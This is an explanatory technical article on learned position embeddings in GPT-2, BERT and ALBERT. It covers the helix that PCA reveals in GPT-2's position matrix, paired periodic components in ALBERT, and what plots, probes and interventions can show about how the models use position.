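# The geometry of learned position embeddings in GPT-2 and BERT, and what happens when it is altered

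## Learned position embeddings and the tests applied to them

A transformer language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Self-attention, the operation that moves information between tokens, does not by itself take their order into account, so the model needs another way to represent position. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 to predict the next token of a text, and BERT, which Google released in 2018 to fill in missing tokens, each have a table with one vector for every position in the input. These vectors are called position embeddings, and the model adds each one to the vector of the token at that position. Both models learn their position embeddings during training, along with their other parameters.

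When researchers plot the trained position embeddings of most GPT-2 models, the vectors form a shape close to a helix. This shape is a property of the embedding table, and the model's later computation may not use it to keep track of order. Finding out whether it does requires some knowledge of how a position embedding passes through the model and what each available test can establish.

### From the table to an attention score

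Count positions and layers from 0, and write tᵢ for the vector of the token at position i and pᵢ for the position embedding. The model starts from their sum:

xᵢ = tᵢ + pᵢ

In GPT-2 small, all three vectors are 768 numbers long. The table, or position matrix (W_pos), has 1,024 rows, one for each position the model accepts. BERT adds a further vector that marks which of two text segments the token belongs to (Li 2026, *Position Encoding in Transformers*). The sum doesn't label its parts, so later components can tell position from content only to the extent that the two lie along different directions.

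The sum xᵢ is the first state of the residual stream, the running vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other positions, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a small network that processes each position on its own. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, writes the stream at any layer of GPT-2 as the exact sum of the token vector, the position embedding, and everything that earlier components have added. So pᵢ is still a term at the last layer, but it may no longer matter there, because other components may have added vectors that cancel it or carry a reworked version of it.

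Layer normalisation complicates this sum a little. It subtracts the mean of a vector's 768 numbers, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned offset. Doubling the whole vector beforehand changes practically nothing afterwards, so the effect of the positional part depends on its size relative to the rest. GPT-2 normalises a copy of the stream before each block and leaves the stream itself alone. BERT normalises the stream itself, once after summing the embeddings and again after every block, so its exact sum holds only up to repeated rescaling. For any fixed input, normalisation acts roughly as a linear map with a single scale factor, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) leaves it out of its formulas for that reason. The scale factor still matters when someone edits the stream, because an edit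 that shortens the vector increases the effect of everything left in it.

Position does its work mainly through attention. Each attention head has a learned matrix Q that turns the stream at position i into a query and a learned matrix K that turns the stream at position j into a key. The attention score from i to j is

sᵢⱼ = (Qxᵢ)·(Kxⱼ) / √d

where d is the width of the head, 64 in GPT-2 small. A softmax converts the scores from position i into positive weights that sum to one, and the head gathers information from the other positions in those proportions. In layer 0 the stream is still tᵢ + pᵢ, so one can multiply the score out. Leaving aside the scale factor from normalisation,

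√d · sᵢⱼ = (Qtᵢ)·(Ktⱼ) + (Qtᵢ)·(Kpⱼ) + (Qpᵢ)·(Ktⱼ) + (Qpᵢ)·(Kpⱼ)

The token-token term depends on the content of the two tokens, not on their positions. The token-position term can make a particular word attend more to particular positions, such as the start of the text, and the position-token term can make a particular position attend more to certain words. The position-position term depends only on the two positions, so if it is large whenever j = i − 1, the head attends to the preceding token in any text.

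In *Rethinking Positional Encoding in Language Pre-training*, Ke, He and Liu (2020) computed all four terms in a trained BERT for a batch of sentences. The two mixed terms were close to uniform, as they had partly expected, since a given word can appear almost anywhere in BERT's training passages. The measurement covered only the first layer of one model. They then built a model without the mixed terms and with separate matrices for position. It averaged 84.47 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, compared with 82.96 for the ordinary BERT design. That model also treated the marker at the start of BERT's input differently, so the gain can't be attributed solely to removing the mixed terms.

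The expansion also leaves out a term that turns out to matter in GPT-2. Queries and keys carry learned constants, or biases, and if b is the query bias then the score includes b·(Kxⱼ), which does not depend on the query's position or token at all. The part of it that comes from position raises or lowers attention to position j from everywhere at once. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, trace much of the model's heavy attention to position 0 to a term of this kind. (The key bias, by contrast, adds the same amount to every score from a given position, and the softmax cancels it.)

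GPT-2 predicts the next token, so each position may attend only to itself and to earlier positions. A causal mask enforces this by setting the attention scores for all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax. BERT has no causal mask because it uses context on both sides.

A transformer with a causal mask can compute a token's absolute position without position embeddings. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) proves this with a construction in which the token at position 0 has a 1 in some coordinate and all other tokens have a 0. A head whose keys are all identical spreads its attention evenly over every position the mask allows. At position i, it averages i + 1 numbers, one of which is 1, and outputs 1/(i + 1), which determines the position. The construction doesn't show that GPT-2 learned to do this. But because GPT-2 has a causal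 mask, *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, the post in which Yedidia (2023) described the helix, goes too far in treating the position embedding as the only way for the model to identify where a token is.

BERT has no causal mask to provide information about token order. Li shows that without position embeddings, shuffling the tokens given to unmasked attention only shuffles its outputs in the same way. BERT must therefore get all its information about order from its position matrix, apart from the coarse hint in the segment vectors.

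Most recent language models have no matrix of learned position embeddings. They use rotary encoding, which rotates each query and key by angles proportional to its position, so that the positional part of the attention score depends on the distance between two tokens. Rotary encoding adds no position vector to the residual stream. Gibson (2025), writing about the lengths of GPT-2's position embeddings, makes the same point about modern models generally. Findings about the curves in GPT-2 and BERT therefore apply to these two families and others built like them.

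### What a plot can show, and what a probe can

Position embeddings with 768 dimensions can't be plotted directly, so every picture of them shows only a few chosen directions. The usual way to choose them is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the embeddings vary most, then the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first, and so on.

A made-up example with five positions, each embedded as two numbers, shows how PCA works. Let the embeddings be, in order, (−3, −5), (−3, −1), (0, 0), (1, 3) and (5, 3). They average to zero, and their squared distances from the centre add up to 88. Measured along the diagonal direction (1, 1), the squared distances add up to 80, the most for any direction. The remaining 8 lie along (1, −1). The first principal component therefore explains 80/88, or 91%, of the variance. Plotted along it, the five positions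 fall in order and are evenly spaced.

The other 9% of the variance can still matter. Suppose some head has a key matrix that responds only to the direction (1, −1). The line has no effect on that head, so all its position information comes from the remaining 9%. Learned matrices can amplify a small direction and ignore a large one, so variance explained measures how much of the spread a plot captures, not whether the model uses it. Barez and colleagues make a related complaint about PCA on model activations in general. They argue that variance can miss information that matters only in certain contexts, and they cite a benchmark in which PCA did worse than most rival methods at finding directions for detecting concepts or steering a model.

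A three-dimensional picture also leaves out more in some models than in others. Yedidia found that three directions explain 90% of the variance in GPT-2 small's position matrix. Wang and Chen (2020), in *What Do Position Embeddings Learn?*, ran a similar decomposition on several models and found that BERT's position matrix needs far more directions than GPT-2's to reach a comparable share of the total.

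Another test uses a probe, a small and often linear model trained to predict a property from a vector. If a probe can predict the position from a vector, the position is decodable from it. Wang and Chen fitted a linear regression from position embedding to position number, using 512 positions from each model and testing on positions held out of the fit. The predictions were off by an average of 1.03 positions for GPT-2, 6.06 for RoBERTa (a retrained variant of BERT) and 34.14 for BERT.

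Each fit used about 410 rows and had 768 coefficients, which is normally enough to match the training rows exactly whatever their labels. Only the errors on held-out positions are therefore informative, and they largely measure how smoothly the embeddings change from one position to the next. GPT-2's change very smoothly. But the regression used only the embedding table, with no text run through the model, so it could reveal little about how any attention head uses the table. BERT's poor score also does not show that BERT lacks positional information, because a head can pick out the neighbouring token without representing its position as a number such as 137.

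Training the probe on the residual stream while the model runs brings it closer to the computation, but a successful probe still doesn't show that the model uses the information, because the stream can hold information that no later component reads. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that decodability and causal effect can diverge in vision transformers that count objects in images. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the vectors at the objects, yet replacing those vectors no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, replacing the vectors flipped the answer, although probes recovered little of the count from them. The study covers counting in images rather than position in text, but it is a counterexample to the same inference, that a model uses whatever a probe can decode.

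### Changing the vectors

To find out whether a model uses something, researchers change it and see whether the output changes. Changing an internal vector during a run is called an intervention. Barez and colleagues measure its effect as M(original run) − M(edited run), where M can be any number taken from the output, such as how much higher the model scores the right next token than a wrong one. Research on position embeddings mostly uses four interventions.

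| Intervention | The edit | What a changed output would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | The token at position i receives pᵢ₊ₖ instead of pᵢ, with the same k for every token | The model responds to absolute place, since all distances between tokens stay the same |
| Average | Every position in a block of neighbours receives the mean of the block's position embeddings | The model needs the fine differences between neighbours that the table supplies |
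| Swap | Two positions exchange their positional vectors while the tokens stay put | The behaviour follows the positional vector, whichever token it is attached to |
| Delete by projection | The part of x that lies along chosen directions goes to zero | Something the model uses lies along those directions |

Deleting a direction w from a vector x gives x − ((x·w)/(w·w)) w. In the five-position example, deleting the diagonal (1, 1) from (5, 3) means subtracting (4, 4), which leaves (1, −1). This removes the large, orderly part and leaves the small part unchanged. A positional subspace consists of the few directions that account for most of the variation between positions. Deleting all of it means repeating the subtraction for each of a set of perpendicular directions that span it.

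The effect of an edit depends on where in the model it is made. Swapping two position embeddings at the input is the same as swapping the tokens' positions, and every later component works from the altered sum. Deeper in the residual stream, subtracting pᵢ and adding pⱼ exchanges only the raw vectors and leaves anything earlier layers computed from pᵢ unchanged.

A large effect does not necessarily support the hypothesis, because the edit may have pushed the residual stream into a region it never occupied in training, where almost any behaviour would suffer. Researchers guard against this by making the same kind of edit where it should have little effect. In GPT-2, Ran-Milo and colleagues zeroed the parts of the key matrices that respond to three particular coordinates of the stream, and attention to position 0 fell. Doing the same for three random coordinates did not change it.

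Null results are harder to interpret, and research on GPT-2's position embeddings has produced several. If deleting a positional direction leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, the model may never have used that direction, or it may have a second source for the same information. Barez and colleagues give this warning about deletion in general, since a redundant copy or another pathway can preserve the behaviour. In GPT-2, the causal mask could be that second source, because it stays in place when the position embeddings are blurred or deleted. BERT has no causal mask, so an edit to its input is easier to interpret, though an edit in the middle of the model can still miss copies made earlier.

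The remaining possibility is that the model does use position from that source, but in a form the edit did not change. Ran-Milo and colleagues found an example of this in GPT-2. When they swapped the raw position embeddings of positions 0 and 1 in the output of layer 0's MLP, the model's heavy attention to position 0 barely changed. They then made the same swap with each position embedding plus what layer 0's MLP produces from it, and the attention to position 0 nearly disappeared. The first swap alone would have wrongly suggested that this attention does not depend on position embeddings.

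## The helix in GPT-2's position embeddings

In *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, Yedidia ran PCA on GPT-2 small's position matrix and plotted each position along the first three principal components, which account for about 90% of the variance. The points form a coil, with the positions in order from one end to the other. Three dimensions are few for vectors of 768 numbers, but more than needed to encode position. Yedidia points out that a single coordinate could store it (0 for position 0, 1 for position 1 and so on), which would put all 1,024 vectors on a straight line.

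Yedidia drew the same plot for all nine GPT-2 models in TransformerLens, a software library for studying the internals of language models. OpenAI trained four of them: small, medium, large and XL. Researchers at Stanford trained the other five on OpenWebText, a public imitation of OpenAI's training text. Eight show a clear helix. GPT-2 XL's curve is only slightly helix-like, and Yedidia had no explanation for this.

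Of the eight helices, Stanford's are shakier and have more loops than OpenAI's, and three directions capture less of their variance. The models all have the same basic design and 1,024 positions, so something in training must determine the number of loops. The only difference Yedidia knew of between the two groups was the training text.

The blog post *Positional Embeddings in a 2-layer attention-only transformer model* describes a helix in a much smaller model too, one with two attention layers and no MLPs, so the helix can form without MLPs or much depth.

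### A formula for the curve

An ideal helix has a radius r, and at each step it turns by an angle ω and advances by a distance c. At position t it passes through the point

p(t) = (r cos ωt, r sin ωt, ct)

and it completes a turn every 2π/ω positions. Take two positions s and t that are d = t − s apart. The dot product of their vectors is

p(s)·p(t) = r² cos ωd + c²st

The first term comes from the circular part and depends only on the distance between the two positions, since cos ωs cos ωt + sin ωs sin ωt = cos ω(t − s). It is r² when d = 0, falls to −r² after half a turn, returns to r² after a full turn, and repeats. The second term comes from the advance and changes slowly. Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by the lengths of the two vectors, so it rises and falls too.

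The straight-line distance between the two points is simpler:

|p(s) − p(t)|² = 4r² sin²(ωd/2) + c²d²

Both terms now depend only on d, so on an ideal helix, positions 10 and 13 are exactly as far apart as positions 500 and 503.

A made-up example shows how the circle and the advance each affect the distance between embeddings. If r = 1, a full turn takes 100 positions, and c = 0.002, the embeddings of neighbouring positions are 0.063 apart, almost entirely because of the circle. The distance rises to 2.0 for positions half a turn apart, then falls to 0.2 for positions a full turn apart, about the same as for positions three steps apart. That 0.2 comes entirely from the advance, without which positions 100 and 200 would have identical embeddings.

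The formula also accounts for patterns that other people had noticed in GPT-2 by different routes. Yedidia links to a Reddit post which observed that many single coordinates of the position embeddings, plotted against position, look something like a sine wave. On a helix they would have to. Each of the 768 coordinates is a fixed mixture of the three helix coordinates plus a constant, and a mixture of cos ωt and sin ωt is just one wave with a shifted starting point:

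a·r cos ωt + b·r sin ωt + e·ct = A cos(ωt − φ) + e·ct

Here a, b and e are the proportions of the mixture, and A and φ follow from a, b and r. Every coordinate is therefore a wave of the same period added to a sloping line. The actual waves only approximate this, and some look more like triangles than sines.

Yedidia also credits Lukas Finnveden with noticing that the cosine similarity between rows of the position matrix is periodic. Wang and Chen had published the same pattern in 2020, in a heat map of the similarity between every pair of positions. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, 2025) credits the helix to both Yedidia and Adam Scherlis, who published an exploration of GPT-2's embedding weights in 2022.

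Periodic similarity is weaker evidence than Yedidia's plot, because many shapes other than a helix produce it. A flat circle does. So does a set of circles in separate planes, each with its own radius rₖ and turning rate ωₖ, for which the dot product is

Σ rₖ² cos ωₖd

The original 2017 transformer used fixed position vectors built from sines and cosines at many frequencies. Wang and Chen's heat map shows periodic patterns for those vectors too. Identifying a helix also requires showing that a single circle accounts for most of the turning and that the curve advances as it turns.

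The result of one of Wang and Chen's tests is consistent with the embeddings advancing along the helix's axis. They trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier, to tell from two position embeddings which position comes later. Its error rate was 1.56% for GPT-2 and 5.08% for the fixed vectors. On an ideal helix, the third coordinate would be enough to order the two positions, since it grows steadily with t. But the classifier had all 768 coordinates, so it may have relied on others.

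### Where the real curve departs from the formula

The first and last positions, 0 and 1023, lie well off the curve. The embedding at position 0 also draws much of the model's attention to that position. Yedidia left position 0 out of every plot because it is always an outlier, and connected this with the special end-of-text token that usually appears there. Yedidia could not explain why position 1023 is an outlier. In the two-layer model, the last position lies close to the origin of the plot, and *Positional Embeddings in a 2-layer attention-only transformer model* tentatively suggests that its embedding matters less because no later token attends to it.

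The early positions in OpenAI's models depart from the formula in a different way. Points at the start of the helix scatter away from the curve that the rest follow. Yedidia suspected that the first vectors lie partly in other directions, and reran the PCA without the first 100 positions. The scatter disappeared, and three directions explained substantially more of the variance. Removing the same positions made very little difference to Stanford's models.

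Yedidia then ran PCA on the first 100 positions alone. In OpenAI's models these points are widely spaced, which Yedidia reads as a sign that telling the first few tokens apart matters a lot in these models. The spacing alone doesn't show that any attention head uses it. PCA also picks new directions for each set of vectors, so the three axes for the first 100 positions differ from those for the whole table, and the plot of the first 100 can't be read as a close-up of the full plot.

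GPT-2's position vectors also differ from an ideal helix in their lengths. Measured from the middle of the helix, the length of p(t) is √(r² + c²t²), which grows towards both ends. With the made-up numbers above, it would rise from 1 in the middle to 1.43 at either end. Gibson (2025), in *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere*, plotted the lengths for GPT-2 small, medium and large and found only moderate variation after the first 100 positions.

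Moderate variation in length is still compatible with a helix if the whole curve sits some way from the origin. Adding a constant vector of length 2 at right angles to the made-up helix leaves its shape unchanged, but the lengths then range only from 2.24 to 2.46. The curve could also bend to follow the surface of a sphere. Looking at a PCA plot isn't enough to distinguish these cases, because PCA subtracts the average vector before computing directions.

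Gibson argues that steady lengths could be useful to the model because of layer normalisation. Before layer 0's attention, GPT-2 in effect divides tᵢ + pᵢ by its length. The token's share of the result is

tᵢ / |tᵢ + pᵢ|

so the position can change how strongly the token's content comes through. If the two vectors are at right angles, then |tᵢ + pᵢ| = √(|tᵢ|² + |pᵢ|²), and if |pᵢ| is also the same at every position, the divisor depends on the token alone. The same word would then reach the attention heads at the same strength wherever it stands. The argument has least force for the first 100 positions, where the lengths vary more, and Gibson did not test whether making the lengths less even would harm the model.

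### How far position and content are apart

Gibson's argument depends on token vectors being nearly at right angles to position embeddings, and they are. The largest cosine similarity Gibson reports between any token and any position is 0.15, for a glitch token, one of the odd strings in GPT-2's vocabulary that hardly ever appeared in its training text. Even at that similarity, treating two vectors of equal length as perpendicular underestimates the length of their sum by only about 7%.

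Small cosines aren't strong evidence that training pushed the position and token vectors apart, however. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04, so most unrelated vectors are nearly at right angles. The directions each table uses are more informative. About 30 directions capture nearly all of GPT-2's position matrix, while the token vectors spread over many more. Those 30 largely coincide with the directions in which the token vectors extend least, which would not happen by chance. A scatter plot of both tables in the discussion under Yedidia's post also shows that the token vectors have little of their length along the three helix directions.

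The separation is incomplete, since the position directions overlap slightly with the strongest directions in the token table. A likely reason is that GPT-2's token vectors share a large common component, and some of it falls on coordinates that the position embeddings use. This component would do little to obscure position, since it adds the same amount everywhere.

The position embeddings are also close to zero in most coordinates. *positional encoding visualization* (2022), a blog post on the position matrices of GPT-2 and BERT, sorted the 768 columns of GPT-2's matrix by length. Roughly 200 columns contain visibly non-zero values, with much more activity in the first 100 than in the rest. These counts come from looking at a coloured image, and the post shows how much the image changes with the range of values assigned to the colours. The helix can lie in three directions and still spread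 over one or two hundred coordinates, because a single direction can have non-zero entries in many coordinates.

If position and token embeddings used entirely separate coordinates, adding them would be equivalent to concatenating them. GPT-2's embeddings come fairly close to this, so the position embedding is easy to isolate in the input, which helps when editing it without altering the token's information.

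### Structure beyond three dimensions

About 9% of the variance in GPT-2 small's position embeddings lies outside the helix's three directions. This remainder might be noise or further structure. Ning and colleagues found that positions trace orderly patterns in more than three dimensions, although they studied the residual stream rather than the position matrix. They ran 128 passages of 1,024 tokens each, from books published before 1919, and recorded the stream after each attention block and MLP in layers 2 to 8. They scaled every vector to the same length, then averaged over passages and layers to get one vector per position. They reduced these vectors to six dimensions with PCA and plotted all 15 pairs of dimensions, and every plot shows a clear pattern along the sequence.

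Ning and colleagues attribute the pattern to GPT-2's position embeddings and conclude that its geometry is high-dimensional. The averaging removes most of what depends on particular words, so something about position must survive in at least six dimensions. But the stream at layers 2 to 8 also contains everything the earlier layers added, which could account for some of the extra structure. In another transformer, described in *The Double Helix inside the NLP Transformer* (2023), the positional signal used all 128 available dimensions at the input but only three after the encoder, where it formed a clean helix. A transformer's layers can thus reshape the positional signal thoroughly, so a shape found deep in the model may not be present in its input.

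The loops are partly a result of applying PCA to smooth data. When the similarity between vectors depends mainly on how far apart they are in a sequence, the principal components are approximately waves of different frequencies, and plotting one wave against another gives a loop or a regular figure. The orderly curves in all 15 plots still show that the vectors change smoothly with position in six dimensions.

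It is also not entirely clear which model the plots describe. The paper names GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, but it numbers the layers from 0 to 11, which fits the 12 layers of GPT-2 small. If the model was GPT-2 Large, layers 2 to 8 are close to its input, not in its middle.

The position matrix itself gives more direct evidence that the curve has detail outside the helix. Capturing nearly all of the matrix takes roughly 30 directions, compared with three for the helix. The matrix also has coordinates that look like triangle waves, which are sums of sine waves at odd multiples of a basic frequency. A single circle can't produce the higher frequencies, so they need additional directions.

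### The same measurement in other models

Not all models with learned position embeddings have GPT-2's pattern. In *Giving LLMs too much RoPE*, Luo and Love (2025) computed the cosine similarity between every pair of position embeddings in several families of models and averaged it by the distance between positions. They examined OPT, trained on general text; Galactica, trained on academic papers; CodeParrot, which uses GPT-2's design but was trained on Python code; and models of GPT-2 small's size trained only on neuroscience articles.

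| Model | Average similarity as distance grows |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, all sizes | Smooth, strong oscillation |
| OPT 350M | Oscillation much like GPT-2's |
| OPT 125M, 1.3B, 2.7B and 6.7B | No regular oscillation of the GPT-2 kind |
| Galactica 125M and 1.3B | Oscillation |
| Galactica 6.7B | Close to a steady fall |
| CodeParrot 110M | Oscillation, but a different one from GPT-2 small's |
| CodeParrot 1.5B | Unlike both CodeParrot 110M and the GPT-2 of the same size |
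| GPT-2 small's design, neuroscience text | Weak fall over about 450 positions, dipping below zero and then returning to it |

Model size alone doesn't explain the differences in the table. Galactica's oscillation fades in the largest model, but in OPT it appears at 350 million parameters and is missing from the smaller and larger models. Luo and Love infer from CodeParrot that the training text shapes the pattern. That is plausible, but the models in the table differ in several ways at once, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the text from that of training length or settings.

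Of the three neuroscience models, one was trained on articles with the tokens in forward order, one in backward order and one in a permuted order. Luo and Love describe the same pattern in all three, a weak decline in similarity with distance, which differs from the pattern in an untrained model. Normal word order is evidently not necessary for nearby positions to develop more similar embeddings. None of the three developed the strong oscillation of OpenAI's GPT-2 small, although they have the same design.

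Luo and Love report that the similarity between GPT-2 XL's position embeddings oscillates, yet Yedidia's three-dimensional plot of them shows no clear helix. Based on the sum of cosines, both results may be explained by a position matrix that contains several circles of comparable size. Three directions could show at most one circle in full and part of another, so the plot would look muddled even though the similarity oscillated. Neither post tests this explanation.

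Similarity can mostly decline with distance even when a model has many circles in its position matrix. The cosines in the same sum have different frequencies, so they all start at their maximum when d = 0, then go out of phase and partly cancel. Galactica 6.7B could have many circles or none, and we can't tell which from averaged similarity. The comparison does show that the GPT-2 helix isn't a general property of learned position embeddings. The same architecture can produce a different curve, so anyone who wants to test what the helix does has to check first that the model has one.

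## Periodic components in BERT and ALBERT

BERT's 512 position embeddings do not form a single helix. *Learned Transformer Position Embeddings Have a Low-Dimensional Structure* (Wennberg and Henter, 2024) applies PCA to the position matrices of four BERT models and eight versions of ALBERT, a more compact relative of BERT. For comparison, it also applies PCA separately to each model's token vectors.

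ALBERT saves parameters by storing each token as a short vector, then multiplying it by a learned matrix to reach the width of the hidden layers, as *Aligned at the Start* (2024) describes. ALBERT's position embeddings are equally short, with 128 numbers each, compared with 768 in BERT-base.

| Model | Variance in top 3 components | In top 10 | Components for half the positional variance | For half the token variance |
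|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT-base-v2 | 44% | 100% | 4 | 39 |
| ALBERT-large-v2 | 40% | 96% | 4 | 39 |
| ALBERT-xlarge-v2 | 31% | 89% | 6 | 33 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge-v2 | 29% | 72% | 6 | 39 |
| BERT-base-uncased | 25% | 62% | 8 | 185 |
| BERT-base-cased | 28% | 64% | 7 | 164 |
| BERT-large-uncased | 23% | 53% | 10 | 238 |
| BERT-large-cased | 27% | 65% | 7 | 198 |

Three components explain 25% of the variance in BERT-base-uncased's position embeddings, compared with about 90% in GPT-2 small's. Eight components explain half the variance in BERT's position embeddings, while 185 are needed for its token vectors. Part of that gap arises because BERT has only 512 positions but about 30,000 tokens. Still, 512 random vectors of the same width would need about 110 components to reach half, so BERT's position embeddings are far more concentrated in a few dimensions than random vectors are.

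Ten components explain practically all the variance in ALBERT-base-v2. The fit is this close only in the smaller ALBERT models. In the largest model, ten components leave more than a quarter of the variance unexplained.

In 2020, Wang and Chen reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that BERT's position matrix needs many components. But they counted the components needed to reach a high share of the total, whereas Wennberg and Henter mostly counted those needed to reach half. Both descriptions fit BERT-base-uncased, where a few directions hold half the variance and 38% remains outside the top ten.

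PCA counts only straight directions, so a circle counts as two dimensions, although one angle is enough to identify any point on it. Wennberg and Henter therefore treat their counts as upper bounds, and a method that allowed for curved shapes might find fewer dimensions.

### Waves in pairs

Wennberg and Henter found that the first ten components rise and fall smoothly with position in all four ALBERT v2 models. The components come in pairs with similar periods, and the two members of a pair behave like a sine and a cosine, so plotting one against the other gives a circle. In ALBERT-base-v2, the top two components trace almost one full turn between positions 0 and 511, while other pairs go round several times.

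A Fourier transform, which splits a curve into waves of different frequencies, shows peaks in ALBERT-base-v2 at 1, 5, 15 and 49 turns over the 512 positions, or periods of about 512, 102, 34 and 10 tokens. A plain 512-point transform measures only whole numbers of turns, so the actual rates may differ slightly. The slowest rotation turns 0.7 degrees per position, enough to distinguish the start of a text from the middle but hardly enough to separate neighbouring positions. The fastest turns 34 degrees per position, so it separates neighbours easily but repeats about every ten tokens.

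Wennberg and Henter point out that ten components is close to the nine binary digits needed to count 512 positions, and suggest that each component may act somewhat like a binary digit. The comparison is loose because each binary digit changes twice as often as the next, whereas these rotations speed up by factors of three to five. BERT and the largest ALBERT models also have substantial variance beyond the tenth component.

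PCA tends to produce waves whenever similarity depends mainly on distance, as in GPT-2's residual stream, and a short calculation shows why they come in pairs. Suppose the inner product (another name for the dot product) of two position embeddings depends only on the distance between them, so that pᵢ·pⱼ = f(i − j), with f the same in both directions. Suppose also that the positions wrap round, with position 511 next to position 0. Then for any wave that makes a whole number of turns,

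Σⱼ f(i − j) cos ωj = λ cos ωi, where λ = Σ_d f(d) cos ωd

Multiplying the table of inner products by the wave returns the same wave scaled by λ, so the wave is an eigenvector of the table, and PCA finds eigenvectors. The sine wave of the same frequency has the same λ, so the two appear as a pair, each explaining the same amount of variance. *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026) uses the same property to argue that the original transformer's fixed sines and cosines are close to an optimal encoding when the statistics of text vary smoothly with position.

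Real positions don't wrap around, so the result holds only approximately. Still, paired waves largely follow from inner products that depend on distance, so they shouldn't count as a separate discovery. The algebra doesn't explain why so few frequencies have a large λ in ALBERT-base-v2, or why those frequencies are 1, 5, 15 and 49.

### Rebuilding the inner products

Wennberg and Henter (2021), in *The Case for Translation-Invariant Self-Attention in Transformer-Based Language Models*, had already computed the inner product of every pair of position embeddings and arranged the results in a square table. If the inner product depends only on the distance between two positions, each diagonal of the table repeats a single value. ALBERT and RoBERTa come close to this pattern, and BERT follows it less closely. Among the ALBERT models, those trained longer came closer to it and also did better on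 language tasks. Longer training could have produced both improvements independently, so the correlation doesn't show that the pattern helps.

The 2024 paper rebuilt this table for ALBERT-base-v2 from its top 1, 2, 6 and 10 components, and the diagonal pattern appeared after only a few. As on a helix, a cosine component and its matching sine together contribute cos ω(i − j), which depends only on the distance between positions i and j. A cosine without its matching sine contributes cos ωi cos ωj, which also depends on the positions themselves.

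Each further pair adds a wave with a different period. If ALBERT-base-v2 had exactly the four rotations above, all of equal size, the inner product would fall from 4 at distance 0 to about 1.6 at distance 5. With the slowest rotation alone, it would hardly change over that distance. With all four, it would climb back to 3.2 at distance 104, where the three faster rotations are all close to a whole number of turns. A few rotations can make nearby positions similar, but they can also create similarities between distant ones. The strength of these similarities depends on the sizes of the rotations, which are not equal in the real model.

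### The first and last positions

Positions 0 and 511 lie away from the circle in ALBERT-base-v2. Wennberg and Henter attribute this to the tokens that appear there. Every input to BERT or ALBERT begins with a special token called CLS, and an input that fills all 512 positions ends with another, called SEP.

The model receives only the sum of a position embedding and a token vector. For example, if p₀ were (1, 0) and the CLS vector were (2, 3), they would add up to (3, 3). Adding (5, 5) to p₀ and subtracting it from the CLS vector gives (6, 5) and (−3, −2), which still add up to (3, 3). Because CLS always occupies position 0 and appears nowhere else, this change doesn't affect the model's output for any input. Training therefore doesn't require p₀ to lie on the curve that the other positions follow.

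This argument is weaker for position 511. SEP also marks the boundary between two text segments and the end of shorter inputs, so changing its vector would change the sums at those positions too. Still, p₅₁₁ is never added to the vector of an ordinary word, so it is less constrained than its neighbours. The explanation doesn't apply to GPT-2's outlier at position 1023, because GPT-2 has no required last token.

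### Earlier tests on BERT

Before anyone had described these components, Wang and Chen found that linear regression recovers positions much less accurately from BERT's embeddings than from RoBERTa's or GPT-2's. Their test of which of two positions comes later ranked the models in the same order, with error rates of 19.72% for BERT, 7.23% for RoBERTa and 1.56% for GPT-2. They concluded that BERT and RoBERTa learn mainly which positions are close together. They reasoned that a model with context on both sides can usually fill in a missing token from its neighbours, so it has little need for exact positions.

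The regression result has another possible explanation. The original transformer's fixed vectors scored an error of 0.0 on the same test. Their slowest waves complete only a tiny fraction of a cycle over 512 positions, so they are practically straight lines, and a linear regression can easily recover position from them. A position matrix built from faster rotations could identify every position and still score badly on this test.

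BERT's later position embeddings are also less well trained. About 90% of BERT's training used sequences of 128 tokens, and only the final part used all 512 positions. Wang and Chen found a visible break at position 128 in the similarities between BERT's position embeddings. In Wennberg and Henter's 2021 plots, the distance pattern is clearest within the first 128 positions, and positions 384 to 511 of the cased BERT models look almost untrained. This undertraining probably isn't the main reason that BERT's variance is spread over so many components, because the variance is slightly more concentrated in the cased models than in the uncased ones.

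It does complicate an experiment that Wang and Chen ran to check their conclusion. They built new models with random weights, except for position embeddings copied from BERT, RoBERTa or GPT-2, and used blocks of 128 tokens from Wikipedia. In one condition, they gave the token at position i the embedding of position 4i, so the order was preserved but neighbouring tokens no longer had neighbouring embeddings. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts better.

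| Source of the position embeddings | WikiText-2, normal → spaced | WikiText-103, normal → spaced |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 147.93 → 198.61 | 12.45 → 323.12 |
| RoBERTa | 157.98 → 199.13 | 12.61 → 14.44 |
| GPT-2 | 172.97 → 171.20 | 25.83 → 25.74 |

Wang and Chen took the damage to the BERT and RoBERTa models as confirmation that their embeddings encode local information. But the normal condition used only positions 0 to 127, where BERT's embeddings are best. With spacing, three quarters of the tokens received embeddings from position 128 onwards. This could explain much of BERT's collapse on WikiText-103, the larger corpus, where RoBERTa hardly suffered, but it can't easily explain the results on WikiText-2, where the two did about equally badly. The lack of damage to GPT-2 is also hard to interpret, since its causal mask can supply information about order whatever happens to the embeddings.

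### How far "helix" fits

The position embeddings of ALBERT-base-v2 have at least four rotations, each with its own pair of directions, whereas a helix has one rotation and a steady advance. Some three-dimensional views of the embeddings would look like a coil, because a fast rotation plotted against part of a slow one circles while drifting to one side. But the slow wave turns back before the end of the text, and such a view leaves out the other rotations.

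The mismatch is greater in BERT. The top three principal components of BERT-base-uncased's position embeddings explain at most 25% of the variance, and no other three directions can explain more, so any three-dimensional plot of the embeddings leaves out at least 75% of the variance.

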